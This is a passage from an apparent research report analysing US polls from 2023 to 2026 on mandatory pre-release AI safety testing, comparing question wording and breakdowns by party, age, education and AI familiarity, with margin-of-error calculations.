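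The difference in wording between AIPI's two questions could also have raised support. In 2023 AIPI asked whether any advanced model should be "required to demonstrate safety", which is stricter than requiring tests. In 2026 it described a bill that required companies only to conduct tests, and said the tests would make sure "bad actors" could not weaponise the systems. People who thought the 2023 requirement too strict might have accepted the bill.

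AIPI's poll of June 2024 cannot fill the gap between those dates, because it is unclear how its question on safety mandates worked.

### The White House proposal of spring 2026

The 2025 AI Action Plan opposed regulation, but in April 2026 news broke that the White House was considering an executive order on testing. The order would create a formal government review of whether new models met safety standards, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the process to drug approval and said AI systems should be released after they had "been proven safe". The process he described is closer to government approval than to a requirement only to test.

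According to AIPI's description to its respondents, the order was still under consideration in June. Claims Journal reports that the administration then settled for the voluntary accord of 29 September. Five months after the proposal became public, companies had made new promises but had no new legal duty to submit their models for review.

Two groups polled Americans on the proposal while it was under consideration. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, had YouGov survey 1,000 Americans on 7 May. Among voters, 82% supported the White House's plan to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. Five weeks later, AIPI asked likely voters about a similar formal safety review, which 65% supported and 19% opposed.

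Opinion is unlikely to have moved by 17 points in five weeks, and the undecided shares were too similar to explain the gap. AIPI told respondents that opponents feared red tape, slower innovation and too much government control over products, while the institute's account of its question mentions no such objections. The institute also presented the plan as White House policy, while AIPI said only that some officials were considering it. The exact cause is unclear, but differences between two polls on the same proposal produced a larger gap than any change in opinion on testing since 2023.

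The institute headlined its result as support by "20 to 1". So few voters were opposed that small changes in opposition would move this ratio a lot, and two more points would have reduced it to about 14 to 1. The institute wants the government to test AI for its effects on families as well as on national security, and it asked about both. It found that 88% of voters wanted evaluations for national security and 87% for the well-being of children and families. Majorities also backed testing for each of 11 possible harms, which the institute listed in random order. Because support varied so little, the answers are better evidence that voters liked the idea of testing than that they prioritized particular kinds of it.

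### Other polls in 2026

Verasight ran its poll on 18 and 19 June, a week after AIPI's. It found that 89% supported independent review, including 53% who strongly supported it, and found the same 89% to 11% split on making companies publish their safety test results.

People were less certain when Verasight asked who should have the final say in a conflict between the government and an AI company over safety. 49% said the government generally should, 16% said the company should, and 35% were not sure. Although 89% supported review, many people were unsure what should happen after one. That is a reason not to read the 89% as the end point of a rise from the 60% to 70% common in 2023.

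Of the polls conducted between August and early December 2026, Quinnipiac's seems to come closest to measuring support for testing. Of the 1,202 adults surveyed from 24 to 27 September, shortly before the accord, 86% supported independent safety standards, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points.

Demand Progress had also published a figure of 86% in November 2025, for national safety standards before release. The match is partly luck, which makes it weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Demand Progress polled likely voters and offered them the alternative of letting developers decide. Quinnipiac polled adults, described a single policy and mentioned a cost. Together, the polls show only that support for standards was overwhelming on two quite different questions asked ten months apart.

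In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Stopping development is a much stronger measure than testing a finished model before release. Someone in either group could favour a testing mandate, but the question was not about one.

AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults at almost the same time, from 24 to 28 September, using a probability panel. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. The published findings do not mention testing.

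| Date (2026) | Pollster | Sponsor | Sample | Wording in brief | Support | Oppose | Not sure or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | YouGov | Institute for Family Studies | Voters, from a sample of 1,000 Americans | White House plan to vet AI systems for safety | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| 18–19 June | Verasight | Itself | 1,690 adults | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% | 11% | Apparently not offered |
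| 18–19 June | Verasight | Itself | 1,690 adults | Companies must publish safety-test results | 89% | 11% | Apparently not offered |
| 24–27 September | Quinnipiac | Itself | 1,202 adults | Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | 9% | 5% |

### Repeated questions in random samples

The comparisons of support for testing all rely on opt-in panels. Surveys that recruit people at random have repeated several questions about AI, and the answers can at least show whether the public's general outlook has changed so much that stable support for testing is implausible.

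Pew Research Center has the longest series. It asks adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives these figures for the share who were more concerned than excited:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
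| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Pew Research Center (2026) based its 2026 figure on a June survey of 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of ±1.8 points. Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and then levelled off. If support for testing followed the same path, most of the increase would have happened before pollsters began asking about testing in the summer of 2023. Later polls would then have shown a stable majority, but not how recently it had formed.

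Other measures of mood did change after 2023. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By September the figure was 53%, despite news of several security incidents, including a hack by OpenAI's agents in July. Gallup also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years. Americans therefore seem to have become somewhat more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026, though not on Pew's question, which lets people choose an even mix of concern and excitement. This shift is consistent with the higher support in AIPI's 2026 poll, but worry about jobs or education could have caused the shift just as easily as worry about untested models.

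The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its probability panel a more closely related question, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" was 65% in February and March 2026 and 68% in June and July. The 95% interval for the change runs from −2.1 to +7.2 points, so there may have been no change.

Most of Annenberg's respondents took part both times, which allows a more precise comparison. Among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, the average shift towards "too little" was 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to +7.1. Attitudes to regulation were fairly steady over these four months, but the survey could detect larger changes, as opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%.

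In 2025, the Civic Health and Institutions Project, a 50-state survey, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results as 27% for "too far" and 41% for "not far enough", with about a third not sure. This single result cannot show whether opinion has changed. Among people with an opinion, about 60% leaned towards more regulation, compared with 80% or more who supported specific safety requirements in most of the year's polls. Support for testing could therefore stay high even if enthusiasm for regulation in general weakened.

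Trust in the government to regulate AI has weakened. Pew found that 62% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively in 2024, and 67% in February 2026. Both times, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Falling confidence in the government might reduce support for government-run tests more than for independent tests, but no pollster has repeated a question that would show the difference. Pew doesn't seem to have asked about testing before release in any of these surveys. Gallup has, using a random sample, but doesn't appear to have repeated its 2025 question on who should do the testing.

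### How strong the case for stability is

There is strong evidence that a majority has consistently supported mandatory testing, but only moderate evidence that the level of support has stayed the same. Since July 2023, supporters have clearly outnumbered opponents in every national poll that asked about a safety requirement before release, including polls that gave both sides' arguments. This pattern held through two changes in federal policy and across several pollsters. A fall to an even split or below would have shown up despite differences in wording.

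A smaller change is much harder to rule out. PPC's results are consistent with a fall of up to about five points, and only for one kind of AI program. AIPI's results since 2023 are consistent with a similar rise or fall among people with an opinion, before allowing for the new wording. Support also has little room to rise once 85% of those people are in favour, so growing enthusiasm might appear as more people strongly supporting testing, which none of AIPI's questions on testing measured.

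If overall support changed, it more likely rose modestly by 2026 than fell. AIPI found more support on every comparable question, YouGov found a smaller share of people undecided, and general attitudes toward AI had become more negative. The evidence for a fall is PPC's drop of one or two points, which its switch from polling registered voters to polling adults could easily explain.

One inexpensive poll would give a better answer. If YouGov asked another 1,000 voters AIPI's July 2023 question word for word, the margin of error for the change would be about four points. The poll would miss a small shift, but it would remove the differences in wording and recruitment that make the current comparisons so uncertain.

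## Differences by party

Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported testing or a similar safety requirement in every poll below. Democrats were clearly more supportive in 2024, but since January 2025 neither party has been consistently more supportive. Between the two surveys by the Program for Public Consultation (PPC), support for mandatory testing rose eight points among Republicans and fell seven among Democrats, while overall support barely changed. Republican support may have risen because a Republican administration took office, but polls from 2026 only partly support that explanation.

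### Majorities in both parties

The table includes questions on testing and on closely related measures, such as certification before release. YouGov broke down the results of its poll for the Institute for Family Studies by 2024 presidential vote, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation polled only Republicans. A dash means the published summary gives no figure.

| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Wording in brief | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
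|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | PPC | AI that makes important decisions must pass tests before use | 76% | 88% | 71% |
| May 2024 | David Binder Research (California only) | Test the most powerful systems before release | 73% | 82% | 73% |
| June 2024 | AIPI | Safety mandates with government certification (format unclear) | 76% | 84% | – |
| January 2025 | AIPI | Release only after a government board certifies safety, or no regulation | 74% | 74% | – |
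| July–August 2025 | PPC | AI that makes important decisions must pass tests before use | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| May 2026 | Institute for Family Studies | White House plan to vet AI systems for safety | 90% (Trump voters) | 79% (Harris voters) | – |
| May 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Mandatory testing, voluntary testing or no prior testing | 71% | Not polled | Not polled |
| June 2026 | AIPI | Bill requiring safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 69% |

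Every figure for Republicans and Democrats is at least 71%. The lowest figure in the table is 63%, among independents in PPC's 2025 survey. Pollsters define independents differently. Independents made up only about 15% of PPC's samples, which suggests PPC counted people who lean towards a party as members of it. AIPI counted such people as independents in June 2026, when they were 305 of its 1,007 respondents.

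The party results start in 2024 because the main poll of 2023 adds little. The AI Policy Institute announced its July 2023 finding of 65% support for a safety requirement without a party breakdown. The institute said only that Republicans favoured a legal pause on AI research by two to one, and that a plurality of them wanted thorough federal regulation. Economic Security Project Action also published no party breakdown from its September 2024 YouGov poll on California's SB 1047. The nearest substitute is the David Binder Research poll, which used almost the same description of the bill. In that poll, support grew by a few points in each party after interviewers gave more details.

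In both national polls from 2024 in the table, support was higher among Democrats than Republicans, by 12 points in PPC's survey and 8 in AIPI's. Seven months after its June 2024 poll, AIPI described nearly the same certification policy, and 74% of each party supported it, according to Transformer. The apparent fall in Democratic support is unreliable because the format of the June 2024 question is unclear. PPC repeated the same question, so its surveys are a better guide to change.

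### The shift behind PPC's steady topline

The Program for Public Consultation does not report the number of respondents in each party, which is needed to test whether the changes within each party exceed sampling error. These numbers can be estimated from its percentages for a few questions, because each national result is the average of the three groups' results, weighted by group size. In 2024, about 42% of the 3,610 respondents were Republicans and 44% were Democrats. In 2025, about 43% of the 1,202 respondents were Republicans and 41% were Democrats.

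That gives roughly 1,520 Republicans in the first survey and 520 in the second. If both groups were simple random samples, the margin of error for the Republican change would be

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24/1,520 + 0.84 × 0.16/520) = 0.038

or 3.8 points. The margin for Democrats, with about 1,590 and 490 people, is also 3.8 points. The rise of eight points and the fall of seven are each about twice as large as that. Weighting makes the true margins wider, but even if they were a third wider, both changes would still exceed them.

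Support among independents fell eight points, from 71% to 63%. The 2025 survey included only about 190 independents, so the margin of error for that change is also about eight points, and the drop is barely distinguishable from chance.

These changes nearly cancelled out nationally. The rise among Republicans added about three and a half points to overall support, while the decline among Democrats removed about three and the decline among independents about one. The share of respondents who rated the proposal's acceptability above "just tolerable" also rose among Republicans, from 69% to 76%, and fell among Democrats, from 76% to 70%.

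The 12-point Democratic lead in support for mandatory testing had become a three-point Republican lead by 2025. The parties converged, but the Republican lead is within the margin of error of nearly five points, so it is not good evidence that Republicans overtook Democrats.

### Whether the new sample explains it

The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) also switched from registered voters to all adults and used different panels, and the Republicans on one panel may favor regulation more than those on another. Comparing support by party for the five other proposals that PPC repeated helps to check this. The table gives support in 2024 and then in 2025, from PPC's two full sets of published results.

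| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | 76%, then 84% | 88%, then 81% | 71%, then 63% |
| Government audits of programs in use | 74%, then 82% | 82%, then 78% | 73%, then 65% |
| Disclosure of how companies trained a program | 67%, then 77% | 81%, then 76% | 64%, then 61% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83%, then 83% | 85%, then 81% | 76%, then 65% |
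| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 83%, then 83% | 86%, then 78% | 80%, then 75% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without human control | 77%, then 75% | 85%, then 77% | 78%, then 63% |

Democratic support fell for all six proposals. It fell by an average of about seven points for the last three, none of which would let the US government inspect companies' AI programs, and by the same amount for testing. The decline was therefore not specific to testing. Either Democrats had become less supportive of AI regulation in general, or the new panels reached Democrats who were less supportive to begin with.

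Republican support changed more selectively, rising by eight to ten points on the three proposals that would let the US government examine AI programs but not on the other three. A more pro-regulation panel would probably have raised support for those as well. Republican support for the weapons treaty started at 77%, about the same as for testing, so it had room to rise, but it slipped. The treaty also involved inspections, but by a UN agency and only of weapons systems. The Republican rise therefore needs an explanation specific to inspection by the US government, though the Democratic fall may not.

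One result from 2025 is hard to reconcile with a real increase in Republican support. PPC divided its respondents by how their states vote and found 74% support for the tests in the most Republican quarter and 85% in the most Democratic quarter. Very red areas had shown 79% support in 2024, although Kull and colleagues describe those areas as congressional districts, not states. If Republicans had become much more supportive, some increase should have appeared where most of them live. Differences in education could be obscuring such an increase, since 93% of people with postgraduate degrees supported the tests, compared with 75% of those who had not gone beyond high school.

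### Whether the change of president explains it

Under PPC's proposal, the government would run the tests or verify the tester. President Biden's administration was in office in February 2024, and President Trump's was in office by the summer of 2025. Republicans may have been more comfortable giving the Trump administration power over AI programs.

Trust in government did differ by party in the expected direction. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). General worry about AI cannot explain PPC's result, because it moved in the opposite direction. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats.

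PPC's own questions allow a more direct check of whether Republicans came to trust federal officials more. The share of Republicans convinced by the objection that the tests would give those officials too much power rose from 68% to 73%, whereas greater trust should have lowered it. But the share convinced by each of the other four objections also rose, by an average of about nine points. The objection about officials rose less than three of those four, which is at best a weak sign of greater trust.

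A clearer shift appears in the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) question on making the federal AI testing office permanent by law. When Trump took office in January 2025, this was still the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, and Transformer reports that 48% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats supported the move. By June 2026 it was the Trump administration's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AIPI found 66% support among Republicans and 67% among Democrats. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 18-point rise among Republicans.

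However, the office's name had changed along with the party in power, and no longer contained the word "safety". AIPI's 2026 question also described the office's work on cyberattacks, bioweapons and foreign AI systems. Republicans may have become more supportive of the office because its work now sounded like national defence.

Some 2025 polls are also evidence against a general partisan reversal. In April, three months into Trump's term, the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to strictly regulate AI, according to Kull and colleagues. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep AI safety and data security rules even if development slowed. Democrats evidently still wanted more regulation than Republicans did, even though Trump would be in charge of carrying it out.

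### Testing as a White House proposal

YouGov's May 2026 poll for the Institute for Family Studies comes closest to testing the effect of the president's name. The institute's *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 90% of Trump voters supported the White House's plan to vet AI systems and 3% opposed it, compared with 79% and 5% of Harris voters. The institute does not give the size of each group, but if each had about 350 people, the 11-point gap in support would be well outside the margin of error.

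Two other questions in the same poll asked about evaluating AI for national security and for the well-being of children and families, without presenting either as White House policy. Support was about equal among Trump and Harris voters. The institute says it had expected the White House's name to put off some Harris voters, and the results fit that expectation.

Naming the White House seems to have made Harris voters hesitate, but few of them opposed the plan. About 16% were neutral, compared with about 7% of Trump voters. The name also seems to have lowered support among Harris voters more than it raised support among Trump voters. The White House plan was backed by 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters, while overall support on the two questions that did not mention the White House was 88% and 87%. This does not fit well with PPC's surveys, in which the change specific to government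 inspection was among Republicans.

The questions differed in more than the name, so the comparison cannot isolate the name's effect. The first asked about vetting for safety in general, while the others named a purpose that almost everyone shares. Harris voters might have answered the first question the same way even if it had not mentioned the White House.

### Six questions from one poll

The AI Policy Institute asked about testing and review in several ways in its June 2026 poll and published the answers by both party and vote, which allows more comparisons. The figures below, from its *AI Crosstabs* (2026), are the shares supporting each policy or choosing it over the alternative.

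| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill in Congress requiring safety tests | 72% | 72% | 69% | 71% | 74% |
| Formal review that White House officials were considering | 66% | 64% | 65% | 64% | 68% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 65% | 56% | 56% | 61% | 60% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 62% | 70% | 62% | 59% | 71% |
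| More review before release, or a focus on AI opportunity | 62% | 74% | 70% | 60% | 77% |
| Review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 64% | 76% | 63% | 61% | 77% |

Support for government testing for national security risks was nine points higher among Republicans than Democrats, while Democrats were eight points more likely to prefer required review over voluntary review. Both gaps are within the margin of error for comparing AIPI's 339 Republicans and 362 Democrats. That margin is nearly ten points, scaled from the one AIPI states for its whole sample. The gap on national security testing also shrinks to one point when the same people are grouped by vote, with support at 61% among Trump voters and 60% among Harris voters.

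The Democratic leads of 12 points on the last two questions are outside that margin, as are the leads of 12, 17 and 16 points among Harris voters on the last three. The party gaps on these two review questions are also larger than the 11-point gap on export controls, which the AI Policy Institute says is the widest in this poll. Another gap, on whether to ban more powerful systems or have no regulation, is 17 points, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans choosing the ban. The institute calls the poll's partisan differences "negligible".

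The format of the question seems to matter more than who proposes the policy. In the first three rows, respondents judged a single policy after reading arguments on both sides, and Republican support matched or exceeded Democratic support. In the last three rows, respondents were also offered a rival option that left more to AI companies, and support for testing was higher among Democrats each time. Republicans may like the idea of testing as much as Democrats do but find the lighter alternative more appealing.

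Among Trump voters, 64% supported the formal review, four points fewer than among Harris voters, even though AIPI attributed the idea to White House officials. This suggests that loyalty to the president was not a strong influence, although AIPI's mention of the White House was a weaker cue than the institute's.

Among Democrats, 28% opposed the national security testing that the administration was already doing with companies, 24% opposed the formal review, and 15% opposed the bill in Congress. Republican opposition varied much less, from 18% for each of the first two to 14% for the bill. Some Democrats apparently object to testing by this administration but not to a law requiring tests, though question order may also have lowered opposition to the bill.

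AIPI offers a different explanation, that Republicans respond more strongly to national security. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to support export controls (72% to 61%) and cybersecurity requirements for AI developers (71% to 65%). But the question that asked people to choose between review and AI opportunity also mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and support for review was 12 points higher among Democrats. A security purpose may make testing more attractive to Republicans, but it did not outweigh the appeal of an option that promised to help American companies develop AI quickly.

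### Republican voters and compulsory testing

Republicans show greater interest in lighter options, but most still chose mandatory testing in the May 2026 poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Among Republican voters, 71% chose mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% no testing before release. These figures add up to 100%, so the results include no undecided group.

AIPI's poll a month later found that 62% of Republicans supported required review, 24% preferred voluntary review and 14% were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 72% chose required review. It is reassuring that the two polls agree, though both sponsors campaign for stronger safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation sent the White House a letter urging mandatory testing the same week it released its poll results.

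Rocco reports in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals* that 89% of the Republicans in the group's poll agreed with Trump's recent statements on Fox News that advanced AI needs some safeguards. If that question came before the one on testing, it may have raised support by reminding people that a law would fit the president's views. The poll also found that 83% were concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI, so it gave respondents both a partisan and a security reason to favour testing. The sample included no Democrats, so the poll cannot show which reason mattered more.

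### How to separate the two explanations

Existing polls usually change who sponsors the testing and what it looks for at the same time. An experiment could vary them independently by showing each respondent one of four versions of a question, chosen at random. In each version, either the Trump administration or an unnamed body would test AI models for either bioweapons risks or unfair decisions about loans and jobs.

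If people were responding to the party in power, naming the administration would raise Republican support relative to Democratic support for both kinds of test. If they were responding to the subject of the test, the partisan gap would be different for bioweapons than for loans, whoever ran the tests. Both effects could appear, and the experiment would show which was larger.

This would take a fairly large sample, because it measures a change in the gap between two groups. Suppose that about 70% of each group support testing, and that 1,300 Republicans and Democrats take part, in equal numbers. For either comparison there would be 325 people in each combination of party and wording, and the margin of error would be

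1.96 × √(4 × 0.7 × 0.3/325) = 0.10

or ten points, before any allowance for weighting. An effect as large as the 11-point gap in the Institute for Family Studies poll would only just be detectable.

PPC could also repeat its question using the 2025 panels while Trump is still president, to check whether the rise in Republican support was specific to one sample. Asking the same question under a Democratic president would be a stronger test of whether the rise depended on which party held power. If Republican support then fell back towards 76% while support for labelling deepfakes stayed level, the party in power would be the most likely explanation.

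## Differences by age and by familiarity with AI

In the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) June 2026 poll, younger voters were much less likely than older ones to support mandatory testing. More of them were unsure, but the difference in opposition was larger. Other polls found smaller age gaps or none, so AIPI's figures probably overstate the difference. There is less evidence on familiarity with AI. In 2023, people who had recently used AI were somewhat more supportive than people who had not. Results for tech workers and for people who rate their own knowledge highly are mixed.

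### Age in AIPI's June 2026 poll

The table breaks down the AI Policy Institute's results on testing and review by age. Each entry gives the percentages in favour, opposed (or choosing the rival policy), and not sure, in that order.

| Question | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill in Congress requiring safety tests | 46–32–22 | 72–10–18 | 76–13–11 | 83–4–14 |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 50–28–22 | 62–22–16 | 67–25–8 | 74–15–11 |
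| Formal review that White House officials were considering | 44–35–20 | 69–15–16 | 66–23–11 | 74–12–15 |
| Government testing for national security risks | 51–26–23 | 60–21–19 | 59–25–16 | 64–20–16 |
| More review before release, or a focus on AI opportunity | 55–28–17 | 69–19–12 | 67–25–8 | 78–9–13 |
| Review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 53–30–17 | 67–20–13 | 66–25–9 | 79–12–9 |
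| Government-led safety standards, or company-led standards | 49–35–16 | 62–22–16 | 54–32–13 | 75–15–10 |

Averaged over the seven questions, support was 50% among voters under 35 and 75% among those aged 65 and over. Opposition averaged 31% in the younger group and 12% in the older one, and "not sure" responses averaged 20% and 13%. Higher opposition among younger voters therefore accounts for about 70% of the gap in support. On the question about required or voluntary review, opposition accounted for only 13 points of the 24-point gap and uncertainty for the other 11.

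The poll included 215 people aged 18 to 34 and 306 aged 65 and over. The margin of error for comparing the two groups is about 12 points, scaled from AIPI's margin for the whole sample. The 13-point gap on government testing for national security risks only just exceeds that margin. The other six gaps are well above it, at 23 to 37 points.

The AI Policy Institute says in its summary that the same majority prefers binding oversight across age groups. But among voters under 35, support was below 50% on three of the seven questions, including the one about the bill that would require companies to test their models. Supporters in this group still outnumbered opponents on all seven questions.

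Most of these younger voters still supported some regulation of AI. Given a choice between mandatory guardrails and no regulation, 75% chose the guardrails and 8% chose no regulation. When the choice was between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and no regulation, 64% chose the ban, about the same share as in the whole sample. Accepting a ban on building such systems seems inconsistent with opposing a law that requires companies to test them, so some of these answers may not reflect settled views.

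Careless answering could explain part of the 26-point gap in support for the bill between respondents under 35 and those aged 35 to 49, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. On the statement that there should be an "off switch" for powerful AI, 74% of the younger group agreed and 13% disagreed, compared with 83% and 5% of the older group. Those differences would arise if 18% to 28% of the younger group picked one of the three possible answers at random and the rest answered as the older group did. The same amount of random answering would lower the younger group's support for the bill by only 7 to 11 points. Carelessness alone is even less likely to explain the gap because AIPI had already given less weight to people who failed attention checks.

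The age groups also differ in race and education. Only 49% of the voters under 35 were white, compared with 90% of those aged 65 and over, and support for the bill was higher among white voters (76%) than among Black (57%) or Hispanic (54%) voters. If support within each racial group had been the same at every age, race would account for about seven of the 37 points between the youngest and oldest groups on the bill. The same calculation for college education gives two points. Both figures are rough, partly because the poll included only 55 Hispanic voters. Party can explain very little of the gap, since Democrats and Republicans supported the bill equally.

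### Age in other polls

The nearest comparison from before 2026 is AIPI's July 2024 poll of Californians. The full results from the AI Policy Institute show almost no age gap on SB 1047, the state's testing bill, which had 60% support among people aged 18 to 44, 56% among those aged 45 to 64 and 59% among those aged 65 and over. On requiring companies to test large models for catastrophic abilities, the results were:

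| Age | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 62% | 14% | 24% |
| 45–64 | 69% | 9% | 22% |
| 65 and over | 71% | 9% | 20% |

The nine-point gap in support between the youngest and oldest groups reflects differences in opposition and uncertainty about equally. The gap could be due to chance, because the poll's margin of error was wide even for the whole sample.

The youngest age group in the California poll extends to 44, which could hide low support among people under 35. But combining the two younger groups in AIPI's 2026 poll gives about 61% support for the bill in Congress, which is still about 22 points lower than support among voters aged 65 and over. Either the age gap was smaller in California, it grew between 2024 and 2026, or AIPI's 2026 sample of young voters was unusual.

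Little evidence shows what the age gap was in 2023. When the AI Policy Institute announced its July 2023 poll, it said voters of all ages wanted officials to act on AI, but it gave no figures by age.

Other 2026 polls suggest that young people do support testing. The Institute for Family Studies reports that "vast majorities in every generation" backed mandatory safety evaluations in its May poll, though again without figures in the text. In a June Verasight poll, 63% of adults aged 65 and over strongly supported making companies publish their safety test results, compared with 47% of adults under 30. The published breakdown by age covers only strong support, so the gap may mean that young adults were less emphatic, not that more of them were opposed.

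Voters under 30 also seem to put less emphasis on regulating AI. In a Fox News poll, 69% of them considered it urgent, compared with 84% of voters aged 65 and over. Among the younger group, 66% said regulations should prioritize protecting the public over promoting innovation, compared with 88% of the older group. About a third of the younger voters chose innovation, which is similar to AIPI's finding that 28% of those under 35 preferred a focus on AI opportunity to more review.

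However, a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in June and July 2026 found that 74% of adults under 30 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more pessimistic about AI. 47% expected it to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 30% of the oldest group.

AIPI's poll, taken days before Annenberg's began, found young voters the least worried about AI, with 41% of those under 35 more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Annenberg's poll found that the young were the most worried. The polls asked different questions, and AIPI polled likely voters while Annenberg polled all adults. But Annenberg's random panel is probably a better guide to young people's views than AIPI's opt-in panels.

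The polls suggest that young people are somewhat less supportive of testing mandates than older people, but the gap is probably smaller than the 26-point average across AIPI's questions. The evidence that young people are more often opposed, and not just unsure, comes mainly from the 215 young voters in AIPI's sample. The best way to check this finding would be to ask a random sample about testing.

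### Education

People with more education are more likely to support testing, mainly because fewer of them are unsure. On the seven questions in AIPI's June 2026 poll, support averaged 71% among college graduates and 62% among other voters. "Not sure" answers account for about six points of that gap and opposition for two. On whether review should be required or voluntary, the gap was four points. It disappears when "not sure" answers are excluded, with about three-quarters of each group choosing required review.

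The bill in Congress is a partial exception. Among graduates, 80% supported it and 9% opposed it, compared with 66% and 15% of non-graduates. Results were similar in California in 2024, where 76% of graduates supported the testing requirement and 8% opposed it, compared with 61% and 13% of non-graduates.

Almost everyone took a side in the Program for Public Consultation's (PPC) 2025 survey, so uncertainty cannot explain its 18-point gap between postgraduates and people with no more than a high-school education. The briefing and ten arguments may have persuaded highly educated respondents more, or the gap may be larger than AIPI's simply because PPC compared the most and least educated groups, while AIPI compared graduates with everyone else.

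### People who had used AI in 2023

Familiarity can mean having used AI, feeling knowledgeable about it, or working in technology. These often go together, but they can have different effects on opinion.

The main evidence on how AI users' views differ comes from the July 2023 Ipsos poll on the voluntary commitments AI companies had just made at the White House. Among people who had used an AI chat or text program in the previous month, 80% wanted Congress to make the commitments law, compared with 71% of all adults. Support for the commitment to security testing was 83% among these users and 77% among all adults.

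These comparisons understate the difference between users and non-users, because "all adults" includes the users. Users made up 15% of the weighted sample, so support for a law among non-users was about

(71 − 0.15 × 80)/0.85 = 69%

which makes the gap about 11 points. The same calculation gives 76% support for security testing among non-users and a gap of seven points.

Ipsos does not say how many users it interviewed. Fifteen per cent of 1,000 is 150, but Ipsos weighted the sample to match a separate estimate of AI use, so the actual number could have been higher or lower. With 150 users and 850 non-users, the margin of error for the gap on a law would be

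1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/150 + 0.69 × 0.31/850) = 0.07

or seven points, which rises to about nine with the adjustment for weighting that Ipsos reports. The 11-point gap would be slightly larger than that, while the seven-point gap on security testing would be within its own margin of about eight points. With only 100 users, even the gap on a law would barely exceed its margin.

Careless respondents who click "yes" to almost everything would also make AI users look keener on regulation than they were, because they would say both that they had used AI and that they supported each commitment. Users did give more positive answers than the whole sample on several other questions. For example, 67% of users trusted the companies to keep their promises, compared with 48% of all respondents, and 83% supported having third parties find and report weaknesses in AI systems, compared with 66%.

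But genuine enthusiasm for AI could produce the same pattern, because someone who likes AI and follows the news about it might both trust the companies and welcome a law. Among users, 63% said they were familiar with the White House commitments, compared with 26% of non-users.

Education can explain only a little of the gap. About 20% of people with a bachelor's or master's degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 12% or 13% of people with less education. From those figures, graduates made up roughly 44% of users and 31% of non-users. If graduates were 15 points more supportive than others, as they were on testing in California a year later, the difference in education would raise support among users by about two points.

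### Tech workers in California

AIPI's July 2024 poll asked Californians whether they worked in tech. In its announcement, AIPI made the same apparent mix-up with emergency shutdown as it did for the whole sample, reporting 70% support for the testing requirement among tech workers. The full results give 60%:

| Testing large models | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Share of those with an opinion |
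|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in tech | 60% | 23% | 17% | 72% |
| Does not work in tech | 68% | 9% | 23% | 88% |

In AIPI's polling, tech workers were less likely to be unsure about mandatory testing and more likely to oppose it. They may have had a better idea of what testing would cost, or have worried about their employers. "Tech" is a broad category, though, and AIPI did not ask these respondents whether they worked on AI.

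AIPI does not publish the number of tech workers, but comparing their answers with those of other respondents and the whole sample suggests that they made up between 7% and 15% of it, or about 70 to 150 people. If there were 100, the margin of error for the 14-point gap in opposition would be about 14 points, after scaling for the wide margin AIPI reports for the whole poll. The eight-point gap in support is well within sampling error.

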